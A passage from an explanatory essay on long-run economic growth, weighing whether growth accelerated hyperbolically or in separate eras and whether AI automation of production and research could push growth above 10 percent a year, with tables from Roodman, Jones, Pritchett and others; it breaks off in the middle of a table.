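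A modest error in one figure can also remove the apparent acceleration. If the economy grew fivefold between the year 1 and 1700, the same pace from 10,000 BCE would have expanded it about 13,000-fold by the year 1. Roodman's series shows only a 49-fold expansion over that earlier period, which would mean that growth later accelerated. But the AI researcher Paul Christiano pointed out in the discussion under Garfinkel's essay that if scholars have underestimated the size of the economy in the year 1, it might have only doubled by 1500. The same pace before the year 1 would imply a 100-fold expansion, which is within the range of error. Christiano, who favours the view that growth accelerated continuously, accepted that this leaves little evidence of acceleration between the agricultural and industrial revolutions.

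Garfinkel nevertheless ran the tests, estimating the scale exponent B from population figures:

| Population data from 10,000 BCE and method | Result |
|---|---|
| Up to 1700, every interval counted equally | B between about −0.2 and 0.5 |
| The same, adding later dates one at a time | B not clearly above 0 until about 1750, though clearly below 1 |
| Intervals weighted by their length | B clearly above 0 for most end dates, but below 1 |
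| Weighted, without the interval 10,000–5000 BCE | B not clearly above 0 until roughly the Industrial Revolution |
| Curves fitted from 5000 BCE until shortly before the Industrial Revolution | Exponential fits better than B = 1 |
| The same, starting in 10,000 BCE | Both curves fit about equally badly |

The evidence for acceleration before industry therefore comes mostly from one interval, which covers the spread of farming, when growth should change under both readings. Adding modern data does not show which reading is right, because, as Garfinkel noted, a made-up history with no growth before 1700 and steady growth of 2 percent afterwards also yields a B clearly above zero. A high B for the whole period, such as Kremer's, is mostly evidence that growth is faster now than it used to be.

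### Whether the Industrial Revolution had causes of its own

Because the statistics were so weak, Garfinkel gave weight to what economic historians say, and most of those he had read describe a break. In Robert Allen's account, for example, expanding trade raised wages in England, which also had unusually cheap coal. Machines that burned coal to save labour were profitable there but would have lost money in countries with low wages and expensive fuel. Using and improving these machines eventually led to organised research, and growth that had started with trade came to depend on invention. Before coal, most energy came from plants, which people ate, fed to animals or burned, so the supply of land limited almost all production.

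The location of the Industrial Revolution also fits this account. China had roughly thirty times as many people as Britain and was similarly advanced, but it made little technical progress in the same period. A theory in which more people produce more ideas does not explain why a small country went first. Its defenders can answer that the theory predicts when a takeoff should happen, while its location is a matter of chance. But if the takeoff depended on English wages and coal, its timing also depended on them.

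Much of the rise in population after 1500 was due to an accident of geography. Potatoes and maize from the Americas grew on land unsuitable for wheat or rice, and they supported many more people in both Europe and China. This was a one-time gain, but fitting a curve through those centuries counts it as part of the normal course of growth.

Christiano objected that a gap of a few centuries between Britain and China is small on a scale of ten thousand years, and that a smooth trend with large random shocks would produce many such gaps. He also argued that if the usual causes (energy, education, finance, law and science) each improve at their own pace, overall growth should speed up gradually. A sudden jump would require them to change together. Garfinkel replied that historians do connect these causes, often as a chain reaction, but conceded that something about the explanations remains mysterious.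 He considered the two readings about equally plausible.

### The exchange with Roodman

Roodman's main complaint in the discussion was that Garfinkel had tested the wrong claim. The essay mostly tests whether the growth rate rises in proportion to the economy's size, which means B = 1. Kremer estimated B = 1, but Roodman's own estimate is 0.55, and any B above 0 is enough for infinite output, so evidence against B = 1 is not evidence for steady growth. The table shows how much depends on the value of B for an economy that grows by 3 percent a year now and follows the equation exactly.

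| B | Growth rate once the economy is five times as large | Years until growth reaches 10% | Years until output is infinite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 times as high | 23 | 33 |
| 0.5 | 2.2 times as high | 47 | 67 |
| 0.25 | 1.5 times as high | 93 | 133 |
| 0.1 | 1.2 times as high | 233 | 333 |
| 0 | Unchanged | Never | Never |

Output grew about fivefold between the year 1 and 1700. With B at 1, growth should have become five times as fast, which even poor data might reveal. With B at 0.5, it should have roughly doubled, and errors in the population figures could easily hide that. Garfinkel's range for the period before 1700, from −0.2 to 0.5, counts against Kremer's value but comes close to Roodman's, and it also includes zero. For growth this century, the size of B matters as much as whether it is above zero, because with B at 0.1, growth would not reach 10 percent a year for more than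 two hundred years.

Garfinkel called the criticism "completely valid". He agreed that B > 0 was the more important hypothesis and that switching between the two versions had made the essay confusing. He also proposed that an estimate clearly below 0.5, based on accurate data from 5000 BCE to 1700, would count against the hyperbolic view. The essay had lacked such a standard. His assumptions about random shocks were simpler than Roodman's, so a rerun might give a different result. Garfinkel had to set aside the period of the Industrial Revolution because he was testing whether population growth explains it. Roodman wanted a forecast, so he had no reason to discard the best figures.

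Roodman also objected that any curve fits any data if the differences are put down to error, so a model has to specify how its errors behave. Kremer checked whether the errors were independent, and Roodman thought Garfinkel had dismissed Kremer's regressions too quickly. Roodman's own curve does poorly on the same check because its errors come in long runs.

He conceded that it was "quite plausible" that growth accelerates in episodes, and he put significant weight on the possibility that the episodes are over. He also doubted that sophisticated mathematics gives more insight than verbal argument when the data are this bad. But he did not accept that separate eras make a future explosion unlikely. He argued that if each era is much faster than the one before, a series of them also leads towards infinite output, and that once output doubles in weeks, the following era could arrive within days.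 Garfinkel partly agreed. He thought that if growth has jumped twice, the chance that it will jump at least once more is probably better than even, though lower than the hyperbolic curve suggests.

### Why some acceleration is certain

One argument, which does not rely on ancient statistics, is that average income has a floor because people need a certain amount of food to live. Pritchett (1997), in *Divergence, Big Time*, put this floor at $250 a year in 1985 prices, adjusted for purchasing power. The lowest five-year average on record was $275, for Ethiopia in the early 1960s. At $250, people would eat about 1,600 calories a day, a level that countries rarely fall below except in famine or upheaval. At that income, about 765 of every 1,000 children would die before the age of five, and a population cannot sustain itself if more than about 600 do.

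Pritchett used the floor to show that the gap between rich and poor countries had widened since 1870. The economist Benjamin Jones applied it to the whole of history in *Comments on "Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?"*, his review of a 2021 report by the researcher Tom Davidson. Jones argued that if growth had always been as fast as it has been since 1870, people in the past would have been impossibly poor. In Pritchett's figures, American income per person was $2,063 in 1870 and grew by 1.7 percent a year from then until 1960. The table applies that growth rate backwards from 1870.

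| Year | Income per person if growth had always been 1.7% a year |
|---|---|
| 1870 | $2,063 |
| 1800 | $634 |
| 1745 | $250 (the floor) |
| 1700 | $117 |
| 1500 | $4 |
| 1000 | Less than a tenth of a cent |

Income per person cannot have grown at the modern rate for more than about 125 years before 1870. Over the ten thousand years before that date, it cannot have grown by more than 0.02 percent a year on average, about one-eightieth of the modern rate. Doubling or halving the assumed minimum income hardly changes these limits.

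The same reasoning applies to total output. If world output had always grown by 3 percent a year, output around 1140 would have supported only one person. At Hanson's farming-era rate of 0.08 percent a year, projecting back from output in 1700 gives one person's subsistence in about 25,500 BCE, when the species was already hundreds of thousands of years old. So if growth in the farming era was anywhere near that rate, it must have been slower before.

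These calculations limit only average growth, so they cannot show whether growth rose smoothly or in steps. Jones made this point and also warned that the ratio between two growth rates depends heavily on the earlier one, a warning that applies to Hanson's extrapolation. A rise to 3 percent a year is tenfold if growth was 0.3 percent before, a hundredfold if it was 0.03 percent, and infinite if it was zero. The floor shows that early growth was close to zero but not how close, so almost any ratio is possible. In every case, though, growth rose by about three percentage points. Jones concluded that there is a historical precedent for growth rising by three points, but no precedent for a rise of nearly thirty.

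Davidson replied that an economist in 1600 could have used the same argument to dismiss growth of 3 percent. He also suggested counting only growth rates that had lasted for several doublings of output, which excludes ratios based on nearly zero growth. His reply is a good answer to the claim that history rules out much faster growth, but it does not make the ratios reliable enough for forecasting. Davidson said that Jones's objection had made him less inclined to rely on them.

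### Evidence that could separate the two readings

Both views allow for another acceleration, but neither makes one certain. The hyperbolic view predicts that growth speeds up simply because the economy gets larger, so half a century without acceleration counts against that view. If history instead consists of separate eras, a long period of steady growth is normal, and we can infer almost nothing from it about whether or when growth will jump again.

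The most promising new evidence comes from radiocarbon dating. Larger populations leave more charcoal, bones and rubbish, so the number of dated remains from each century roughly indicates how many people lived in a region. Unlike most older population figures, this measure does not depend on an assumed growth rate. But old deposits decay, and correcting for this lowers estimates of growth over thousands of years, according to *Why are population growth rate estimates of past and present hunter–gatherers so different?*

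Lima, Gayo and colleagues (2024), in *Positive feedbacks in deep-time transitions of human populations*, used this method for eight regions. The main upward shift came about 10,400 years ago in the Middle East, 6,400 in Europe, 5,700 in East Asia and 2,300 in Australia. Jumps that are abrupt in each region but thousands of years apart would look like smooth acceleration in a world total, which is one reason world figures cannot settle the dispute. Lima and colleagues also found that growth came in waves, with ten in Europe over 8,000 years. Within the waves, growth sped up as the population increased, as in the Industrial Revolution, and later slowed.

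That seems to support the idea that size drives growth, at least for a while. But any smooth burst of growth starts slowly, speeds up and then slows down, so a study that selects periods of growth and smooths the data over 200 years will tend to find this pattern whatever the cause. Climate is another possible explanation. *Multicentennial cycles in continental demography synchronous with solar activity and climate stability* reports growth cycles on all six inhabited continents between 9,000 and 3,000 years ago, often in step with changes in solar activity.

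Other findings fit poorly with sharply separated eras. According to *Agentic processes in cultural evolution*, early farming populations in the Fertile Crescent grew about as fast as hunter-gatherer populations in western North America, and the faster growth that farming made possible is hard to detect until thousands of years later. *A model of long-term population growth* describes periods of roughly exponential growth on nearly every continent, regardless of how people got their food, with declines and long plateaus in between. This is closer to the pattern Garfinkel thought most likely if the hyperbolic view is wrong, in which growth was irregular within each era and stayed below a rough ceiling that rose when the way of life changed.

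*A Bayesian approach for fitting and comparing demographic growth models* presents a method for comparing growth patterns that allows for sampling error and uncertain dates. Applied to the Japanese island of Kyushu, it showed a marked change in population growth about a century after the first evidence of rice farming. A similar comparison across many regions could directly test Roodman's curve against Hanson's model, because the two differ widely for the farming era. Roodman's curve implies that growth rose from 0.02 to 0.2 percent a year between 5000 BCE and 1000 CE. In Hanson's model, growth stayed close to 0.08 percent from the time farming had taken over until industry began to matter. Growth rates averaged over a thousand years or more would be enough to tell these apart if they were accurate to within a factor of two.

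## The view that steady growth is the normal state of a modern economy

Early growth is disputed, but the data since the Industrial Revolution are much better. Economists who forecast growth usually start with this later period, in the countries that have the most advanced technology. Income per person in those countries has grown at much the same rate for about 150 years. On this view, growth did accelerate, but the acceleration ended more than a century ago, and a forecast for this century should assume steady or slower growth.

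### The record since 1820

In Maddison's figures, income per person in the United States rose from $1,257 in 1820 to $31,178 in 2008, at 1990 prices, or about 1.7 percent a year. Growth sped up at first, from 1.3 percent a year before 1870 to 1.8 percent between 1870 and 1913. Since then it has varied from decade to decade without any upward trend. The table uses Maddison's figures up to 2000, and later ones from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), the World Bank and the American national accounts.

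| Period | World output, growth per year | US income per person, growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1950–60 | 4.7% | 1.7% |
| 1960–70 | 5.0% | 2.9% |
| 1970–80 | 3.8% | 2.1% |
| 1980–90 | 3.1% | 2.2% |
| 1990–2000 | 3.1% | 2.1% |
| 2000–10 | 3.9% | 0.8% |
| 2010–19 | 3.5% | 1.6% |
| 2019–25 | 2.9% | 1.8% |

The last row includes the pandemic. World growth returned to an average of 3.5 percent in 2024 and 2025, according to the IMF's *World Economic Outlook Update* (2026).

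World growth peaked in the 1960s, but that peak is weak evidence about growth in frontier economies. Davidson (2021) explains in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* that many economists divide world growth into three parts: growth per person in frontier economies, catch-up growth elsewhere, and population growth. After 1950, Europe and Japan were rebuilding and adopting American methods while world population was growing by about 2 percent a year. Population growth has since fallen by half. In the 2000s, China and India raised world growth again, during the weakest American decade in the table. Rebuilding and catch-up growth eventually end, so lasting growth depends on the frontier economies.

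Frontier growth can be very predictable. In *Asiaphoria Meets Regression to the Mean*, Pritchett and Summers (2014) projected Denmark's 2010 income per person from its 1910 income of $3,891 and its growth rate of 1.9 percent around 1900. They got $23,212, and the actual figure was $23,513. However, they counted only 94 years of growth, and a full century gives about $26,000, which is 11 percent too high but still close. They also warned that such examples are partly circular, because a country counts as a leader today only if it kept growing. Argentina was about as rich as France or Germany in 1890 but later fell behind. Davidson adds that the steady trend is less striking for England and for Western Europe as a whole than for the United States.

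Nielsen (2016), in *Mathematical Analysis of the Historical Economic Growth*, tried to date the end of the acceleration by plotting 1 divided by output, which falls in a straight line if growth is hyperbolic with a scale exponent of 1. In Maddison's data, Western Europe departs from its line toward slower growth between 1900 and 1910, and the world does so around 1955. The world fell behind its curve even though the fastest growth on record came in the 1960s, because the curve reaches infinity in 1972 and so required growth of about 8 percent in 1960. Eastern Europe and the territory of the former Soviet Union fell behind their curves by about 1890, although they were poorer than Western Europe. The dates therefore fit only loosely with the usual explanation that growing rich ended the acceleration.

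### Why more output stopped producing more people

That explanation starts from the feedback loop in which more output fed more people, who had more ideas. Around 1880, families in the richer countries began having fewer children even as their incomes rose, a change called the demographic transition. Extra output now goes to about the same number of people, who become richer and usually better educated, so population is no longer an input that grows with output.

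Davidson describes two theories of why this happened. In one, people choose smaller families once their incomes are high enough. In the other, faster technological change makes schooling more valuable, which encourages parents to have fewer children and educate each one for longer. In both theories, only capital and technology still grow in response to output, and with realistic numbers their combined returns are too weak to keep growth accelerating.

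Davidson concludes that the hyperbolic equation's failure after 1900 does not discredit its account of earlier growth, because the equation assumes that more output leads to more people. This defence is reasonable, though economists worked it out after the acceleration had stopped. It also does not explain why technological progress has not sped up nearly as much as Kremer's model implies. World population is about five times as large as it was in 1900, which in that model should have made technology advance about five times as fast, even without the loop from output to population.

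### How the number of researchers sets long-run growth

The leading answer is that each improvement makes the next one harder. The economist Charles Jones (a different person from Benjamin Jones, who reviewed Davidson's report) has built a model of growth on this idea. Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, sets out a simple version with two main equations:

output = A^σ × (workers making goods)

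growth rate of A = R^λ × A^(−β)

A is the stock of ideas and R is the number of researchers. The exponent σ measures how much ideas raise output, and λ allows for researchers duplicating one another's work. The important exponent is β, which measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is zero, a fixed number of researchers can keep technology growing at a constant rate forever, but if it is above zero, the same number achieves a smaller percentage improvement each year.

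For A to grow at a constant rate, the right-hand side of the second equation must stay constant, so R^λ has to rise as fast as A^β. If n is the yearly growth in the number of researchers, technology must then grow at λn/β. Income per person depends on A^σ, which gives

long-run growth of income per person = γ × n, where γ = λσ/β

Jones estimates that β is about 3 for the American economy if λ is 1. With σ also set to 1, γ is one third. Every 1 percent improvement in technology then makes the next one about 3 percent harder, so the number of researchers has to grow by 3 percent a year to keep technology growing by 1 percent.

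| Growth in number of researchers per year | Doubling time for researchers | Long-run growth of income per person |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | Never | Fades towards zero |
| 1% | 70 years | 0.33% |
| 3% | 23 years | 1% |
| 6% | 12 years | 2% |
| 30% | 2.6 years | 10% |

A one-time increase in research raises growth only temporarily. Suppose the number of researchers is growing by 3 percent a year and technology by 1 percent, and a government suddenly doubles their number. Technology at first grows by 2 percent a year. But the extra discoveries use up the easier ideas sooner, so after 14 years growth has fallen halfway back, to 1.5 percent, and it eventually returns to 1 percent. Income ends up about 26 percent higher than it would have been.

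The share of people doing research can rise for a long time, but it cannot exceed 100 percent, so in the very long run the number of researchers can grow only as fast as the population. Economists call the model semi-endogenous because people inside it produce the ideas, but its long-run growth rate depends on population growth, which the model takes as given. The last row of the table shows that human researchers are far from sustaining growth of 10 percent, unless automation lets machines do research too.

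As in Kremer's model, the population that matters is everyone whose ideas a country can use, so a country whose own population grows faster does not necessarily get rich faster.

### Evidence that ideas are getting harder to find

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) collected evidence on the value of β in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* They defined research productivity as the growth rate of technology divided by the number of researchers. For the whole American economy, they measured technology growth as the part of output growth that extra labour and capital do not explain. To measure research effort, they divided spending on research and other intellectual products by the earnings of college-educated men, which gives roughly the number of researchers the money could hire.

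Research effort rose 23-fold between the 1930s and the 2000s, while the growth rate of technology fell by a little under half. Research productivity therefore fell 41-fold, or by about 5 percent a year, halving roughly every 13 years.

Research productivity could fall nationally but stay constant within each industry if researchers were spreading over more and more products, so Bloom and colleagues also looked at particular technologies. The number of transistors on a computer chip doubled about every two years for decades, but by the end each doubling took 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Research productivity fell by about 5 percent a year for crop yields, and at a similar rate for treatments for cancer and heart disease. It also fell in more than 85 percent of the firms they studied, although the company data are less reliable. Estimates of β range from 0.2 for computer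 chips to 6 or 7 for corn and soybeans. Chips improved quickly partly because ideas there ran out unusually slowly, and partly because companies kept hiring more researchers.

The title can mislead because the paper counts an idea as a fixed percentage improvement. A researcher who adds the same absolute amount to a technology that is now ten times better counts as a tenth as productive. Bloom and colleagues acknowledge that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" would be a more accurate title. But the units do not explain the whole decline in research productivity, because with β at 3, even absolute improvements of a fixed size are becoming harder to make. Harder ideas alone do not mean that growth must stop, as the essay *Ideas getting harder to find does not imply stagnation* argues. Growth can continue as long as research effort grows fast enough to compensate.

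### Why growth might fade

Whether research effort can keep growing depends on where past growth came from. Jones divided average American growth since about 1950 into its sources:

| Source | Contribution to growth of 2% a year |
|---|---|
| More years of schooling | 0.5 points |
| More of the population in paid work | 0.2 points |
| Better use of talent, as discrimination declined | 0.3 points |
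| A larger share of workers doing research | 0.7 points |
| A growing population | 0.3 points |

Only the last source can continue indefinitely. Schooling rose by almost a year per decade through the twentieth century and has since levelled off, and the gain from ending discrimination by employers can happen only once. If nothing replaces the other sources, growth in living standards eventually falls from 2 percent a year to about 0.3 percent.

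The split between the last two rows is uncertain. Jones knew that new ideas had added roughly one percentage point a year to growth, but had to assume that γ was one third to divide this between a growing population and a rising share of researchers. If γ were 1, population growth of 1 percent a year would account for the whole percentage point, which would be hard to reconcile with evidence that research has grown much faster than population.

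If most American growth came from temporary sources, as the table suggests, the economy was never in a steady state, and growth stayed near 2 percent because new temporary sources happened to replace the ones that faded. The long, steady trend is then a weaker guide to future growth than it looks on a chart.

Growth in research employment has already slowed. In the United States it fell from 3.4 percent a year between 1981 and 2003 to 2.1 percent between 2003 and 2018. Most of the slowdown disappears when China and Russia are counted with the rich countries, although some Chinese research helps China catch up rather than advancing the frontier. Many more people could also become researchers. Fewer than two people in a thousand worldwide do research, and few people in poor countries get the chance. Jones calculates that a threefold to sevenfold increase in the number of researchers would eventually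 raise incomes by 44 to 91 percent. If half of that gain came within a century, it would add 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points a year to growth. This could offset much of the expected slowdown, but growth would remain far below 10 percent.

A shrinking population would make matters worse. Fertility in high-income countries had fallen to 1.7 children per woman by the late 2010s, and a population needs slightly more than two to replace itself. Jones (2022), in *The End of Economic Growth?*, worked out what happens if population falls forever at a rate of η a year. Income per person approaches a ceiling:

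final income = current income × (1 + g / (γη))^(γ/λ)

Here g is the current growth rate of income per person. If g and η are both 1 percent, γ is one third and λ is 1, the multiple is the cube root of 4, or about 1.6. Other plausible values give a multiple of 1.9. Living standards would stop rising at 60 to 90 percent above today's level, while the population shrank towards zero. Even if ideas did not get harder to find, income would level off at 2.7 times today's. A constant population would avoid this ceiling, because a fixed number of researchers would keep adding ideas, though the stock of ideas would grow by a smaller percentage each year.

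This calculation shows how strongly the model depends on population, but it is a poor forecast. It assumes that the population shrinks at the same rate for centuries and that the share of people doing research never rises. Jones notes that groups with large families could eventually make up a larger share of the population and raise the average birth rate.

### Why steady growth is hard to explain

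Supporters of the accelerating view reply that economists have never explained steady growth very well. Roodman complains that standard models assume steady progress in technology, and Davidson found that the same is true of most of the models researchers use to forecast world output to 2100. The steady growth those models forecast therefore cannot count as evidence that growth will stay steady.

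Models that do try to explain technology usually produce steady growth only if one number has exactly the right value. Suppose a fixed group of researchers adds new technology each year in proportion to A^φ, and technology is growing by 2 percent a year. If φ is exactly 1, growth stays at 2 percent forever. If φ is 1.1, technology becomes infinite after 500 years. If φ is 0.9, growth falls to 1 percent over the same period. Economists call this requirement for an exact value a knife-edge condition. A 2007 proof by the economist Jakub Growiec, which Davidson cites, shows that a wide class of growth models needs some such condition.

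A φ close to 1 would be enough to explain growth that looks steady for 150 years. With φ at 1.02, growth would rise only from 2 to about 2.1 percent in that time, too small a change to detect in real data. But a β of 3 corresponds to a φ of −2, which is far below 1.

Jones's model avoids this problem by relying on population growth. People reproduce in proportion to their numbers, so exponential population growth needs no special coincidence. Davidson finds this persuasive enough to put about 75 percent probability on population growth being the ultimate explanation of recent steady growth. But this explanation also assumes that population grows at a constant rate. That is no longer true, so the model that best explains past steady growth now predicts slower growth.

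Davidson also considered a model by the economist Pietro Peretto in which market forces keep growth steady. Faster innovation attracts new firms, which spreads research more thinly and slows innovation again. This avoids the knife edge, but it requires the number of firms to grow faster than the population, whereas many industries have become more concentrated. The model also implies that a ban on new firms would lead to infinite output.

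Steady growth may therefore be a temporary phase. This gives some support to people who expect another acceleration, but at least as much to people who expect stagnation.

### Countries that have grown by more than 10 percent a year

Some countries have grown far faster than the frontier economies. The table gives rounded growth rates of total output from official statistics and, for France, from Maddison.

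| Country | Period | Average growth per year | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 1979–2010 | 9.9% | Catch-up |
| China | 2003–07 | 11.7% | Catch-up |
| Japan | 1966–70 | 11% | Catch-up |
| South Korea | 1986–88 | 12% | Catch-up |
| Guyana | 2020–24 | 40% | New oil fields |
| France | 1946–49 | 19% | Recovery from war |
| United States | 1941–43 | 18% | Mobilization for war |

These cases show that a whole economy can build factories, move workers and reorganise itself quickly enough to grow by more than 10 percent a year. China, with over a billion people, averaged close to that rate for three decades and increased its output about twentyfold.

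But catch-up growth depends on technology that others have already invented. Japan's income per person was a third of the American level in 1960 and grew by 5.8 percent a year until 1985, while American income per person grew by 2.1 percent. Romer, in *Economic Growth*, attributes much of the difference to copying industrial practices from the leading countries. A steelmaker that adopts a proven furnace design can make decades of progress with one investment. Once its plants are as good as the best in the world, it has to wait for new designs or invent them.

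Resource finds raise output in another way. Guyana, which has about 800,000 people, began pumping oil offshore at the end of 2019. Over the next five years, its output grew by between 20 and 63 percent a year. Each new production ship adds a fixed number of barrels a day, so keeping up the same percentage growth would take ever more ships and ever larger oil fields. Gabon had a similar boom from 1968 to 1976. Its income per person grew by 9.3 percent a year during the boom, then shrank by 2.7 percent a year in the period that followed.

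Post-war recoveries mostly restore what a country already had. French output doubled between 1945 and 1949, but only to about its 1939 level. Engineers and skilled workers had survived, and repairing a bridge could put a whole railway line back into use. The American war boom is the only case in the table from a country at the technological frontier. About one worker in seven was unemployed in 1940, and the government put idle people and factories to work making weapons. That idle capacity could be brought into use only once, and output fell by more than a tenth in 1946.

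Pritchett and Summers studied how long fast growth lasts. They used a statistical method to divide each country's history into periods of at least eight years with different growth rates, and found 28 in which income per person grew by more than 6 percent a year. None averaged 10 percent. The fastest was 9.8 percent, in Trinidad and Tobago from 2002. (They left out Equatorial Guinea, a small oil producer with extreme growth rates.) The East Asian cases were among the longest:

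| Country | Fast period | Growth of income per person per year | Growth in the next period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 1959–70 | 9.0% | 3.4% |
| South Korea | 1962–82 | 6.3% | 8.4% |
| South Korea | 1982–91 | 8.4% | 4.4% |
| Taiwan | 1962–94 | 6.8% | 3.5% |
| China | 1977–91 | 7.6% | 8.6% |
| China | 1991–2010 | 8.6% | Still under way when the data ended |

The median fast period lasted nine years, and median growth afterwards was 2.1 percent, close to the world average. Only two of the periods, one in South Korea and one in China, were followed by even faster growth. The nine-year median is not very informative, because the method excludes anything shorter than eight years and seven of the periods had not finished. The finding that growth falls back is much more secure. Across countries, an extra percentage point of growth in one decade predicted only about 0.2 to 0.4 points of extra growth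 in the next.

Pritchett and Summers used this pattern to forecast China's growth when many others expected the boom to continue. Their main estimate for 2013 to 2023 was 5 percent a year per person, compared with 9.7 percent if the previous pace had continued. According to official Chinese figures, growth since then has been a little under 6 percent, so the forecast was somewhat too low but far better than extrapolation. The method cannot predict a change in the world average itself. In 1700, fast-growing countries would also have tended to fall back towards the average, which was then close to zero.

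Catch-up growth in poorer countries could still raise the world average for a while. Americans earn about three and a half times as much as the average person worldwide. If everyone else closed that gap in fifty years, it would add about 2.5 percentage points a year to world growth. Closing it in twenty years would add about 6.5 points. If American income per person also grew by 2 percent a year and world population by 1 percent, the world economy would then grow by nearly 10 percent a year. That would require all poorer countries to catch up faster than Japan, South Korea or China did, and the extra growth would end once they had nothing left to copy from richer ones.

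## The argument that nothing in economics forbids growth above 10 percent

Catch-up growth ends because it depends on copying, and wartime booms end because they depend on idle capacity. A more general argument for growth above 10 percent a year, which would apply even to an economy with nothing left to copy, is that growth theory sets no maximum rate. The standard models give rates of 2 or 3 percent because one important input, human labour, grows slowly however much people invest. Extra output can be used to build more machines, but since the demographic transition it has not led to more workers. If machines could do the workers' jobs, investment could increase nearly every input, and the same models would give much higher growth rates.

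The claim is conditional on such machines existing and being cheap, and it leaves physical limits aside. It is still stronger than saying that economists can't rule out such growth, because the models give a growth rate for any set of assumptions about the machines.

### Why machines alone do not keep an economy growing

The usual starting point is a model by the economist Robert Solow:

output = A × K^α × L^(1−α)

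K is capital, L is the number of workers and A is the level of technology. The exponent α, usually put at about one third, measures how much production depends on capital. Each year people invest a share s of output, and a share d of the existing capital wears out, so

growth of capital = s × (output / capital) − d

Suppose people invest 30 percent of output, 5 percent of capital wears out each year, and a dollar of capital initially goes with 50 cents of output a year. Capital then grows by 10 percent a year. But the workforce is fixed, and a bakery with ten bakers gains much more from its second oven than from its twentieth. As machines pile up, output per machine falls:

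| Capital (start = 1) | Output (start = 1) | Output per dollar of capital | Growth of capital | Growth of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | $0.50 | 10% | 3.3% |
| 2 | 1.26 | $0.31 | 4.5% | 1.5% |
| 3 | 1.44 | $0.24 | 2.2% | 0.7% |
| 5.2 | 1.73 | $0.17 | 0% | 0% |

In the last row, replacing worn-out machines takes all the investment, and growth stops. Investing 60 percent of output instead of 30 would only raise final output from 1.7 to 2.4 times its starting level.

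Lasting growth per worker therefore has to come from technology. If A improves by g a year, output per worker eventually grows by g / (1 − α) a year, because some of the extra output from better technology is invested in more capital. If α is one third, technology has to improve by about 1.3 percent a year for output per worker to grow at the familiar 2 percent.

*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, 2017) builds on a model by the economist Joseph Zeira in which α is the share of tasks that machines perform. With the same 1.3 percent improvement in technology, growth rises to 2.7 percent a year when machines do half the tasks and passes 10 percent when they do about 87 percent of them. In this model, two centuries of automation should already have raised growth, but growth in the frontier economies has been steady. Aghion and colleagues therefore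 modify the model, for example by treating the tasks that people still do as weak links.

### Growth when machines do all the work

If machines do everything, α is 1 and labour drops out of the equation. Adding machines no longer brings diminishing returns, because each new machine comes with the machine workers to run it. Output per unit of capital stays constant, and

growth = investment share × output per unit of capital − depreciation

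With the numbers above, this is 0.3 × 0.5 − 0.05 = 0.10, or 10 percent a year. Capital also grew at that rate in the first row of the table, but now it keeps growing that fast, and output grows with it.

| Investment share | Output per dollar of capital | Depreciation | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | $0.50 | 5% | 10% | 7.3 years |
| 20% | $0.50 | 5% | 5% | 14 years |
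| 40% | $0.50 | 5% | 15% | 5 years |
| 30% | $0.25 | 5% | 2.5% | 28 years |
| 30% | $1.00 | 5% | 25% | 3.1 years |
| 30% | $0.50 | 10% | 5% | 14 years |
| 100% | $0.50 | 5% | 45% | 1.9 years |

Full automation does not guarantee fast growth. If machine workers are so expensive that a dollar of capital yields only 25 cents of output a year, the economy grows more slowly than it does today.

Investment shares of 20 to 40 percent are realistic. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, note that Western countries have historically saved about a fifth of output and some East Asian countries around two fifths. People might save more if returns were higher. In a simple model from *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (Hanson, 1998), investors demand a return of about 3 percent plus the growth rate of consumption. In the 10 percent example, capital earns 45 percent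 after depreciation, so these investors would want to invest 94 percent of output. I don't read this as a forecast of behaviour, because the rule describes an economy with returns of around 5 percent.

Output per dollar of capital is harder to estimate. The United States has about $70 trillion of capital and produced about $29 trillion of output in 2024, or 41 cents per dollar, which would give growth of 7.4 percent. But that output also required human labor. In an automated economy the machine workers are themselves part of the capital, so the figure depends on what they cost. It also depends heavily on how capital is defined. Hanson's paper counts skills and knowledge as capital, and on that basis people in 1995 invested 56 percent of income at a return of 15 percent. With depreciation of 5 percent, the same formula gives 3.4 percent, which was the actual growth rate. Hanson chose one of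 the inputs somewhat arbitrarily, so this match is only a consistency check, not independent evidence.

### When growth keeps accelerating

With constant technology, an automated economy grows quickly but steadily. If technology also improves by 1 percent a year for outside reasons, growth in the example starts at 11 percent. It reaches 26 percent after 70 years, when output per unit of capital has doubled, and 56 percent after 140. Aghion and colleagues call this a Type I growth explosion, in which the growth rate rises without limit but output is finite at every date. In a Type II explosion, output becomes infinite at a finite date, as in hyperbolic growth. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that the usual equation, in which the growth rate depends on a power of size, leaves out Type I explosions, so people who use it tend to assume that all accelerating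 growth leads to infinite output at a finite date.

A Type II explosion requires rising output to improve technology. Suppose machines also do the research, so that research effort grows with the economy. If ideas get harder to find as fast as Bloom and colleagues estimated, doubling research effort eventually raises technology by 26 percent. If the economy also doubles its capital, and machines do all the work, output rises by a factor of 2 × 1.26, or about 2.5. Because output more than doubles, the economy can then expand its inputs by even more. With α at one third, the same doubling multiplies output by only 1.6, and the process fades.

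Starting from 10 percent a year, growth in the fully automated version would reach 20 percent after about twenty years, when output was 16 times as large, and would become infinite after about forty. This ignores depreciation and assumes that technology at first grows a quarter as fast as output. Growth would not actually become infinite, because real economies grow in steps, and Ord shows that the time each step takes would have to shrink to zero. Delays do much less to prevent fast but finite growth. Erdil and Besiroglu found that lags of a few years between investing and getting the new machine workers reduced growth only slightly.

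### How much has to be automated

Davidson argues that automation could restore the feedback loop that the demographic transition broke, with AI systems taking the place of people. This would make the long historical record somewhat relevant again.

Automation does not have to be complete. Suppose technology improves by 1 percent. The extra output pays for more capital, which eventually rises by 1 / (1 − α) percent. If machines do a share ξ of research, research effort rises by ξ / (1 − α) percent. Growth accelerates if this is more than β, the percentage by which the next improvement has become harder:

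ξ / (1 − α) > β

Aghion and colleagues derived a more general form of this condition. Their published proof contained a mistake, but the economist Philip Trammell supplied a correct one. The table applies the condition with β = 3, the estimate for the American economy.

| Share of production done by machines | Share of research done by machines | Extra research effort per 1% better technology | Does growth keep accelerating? |
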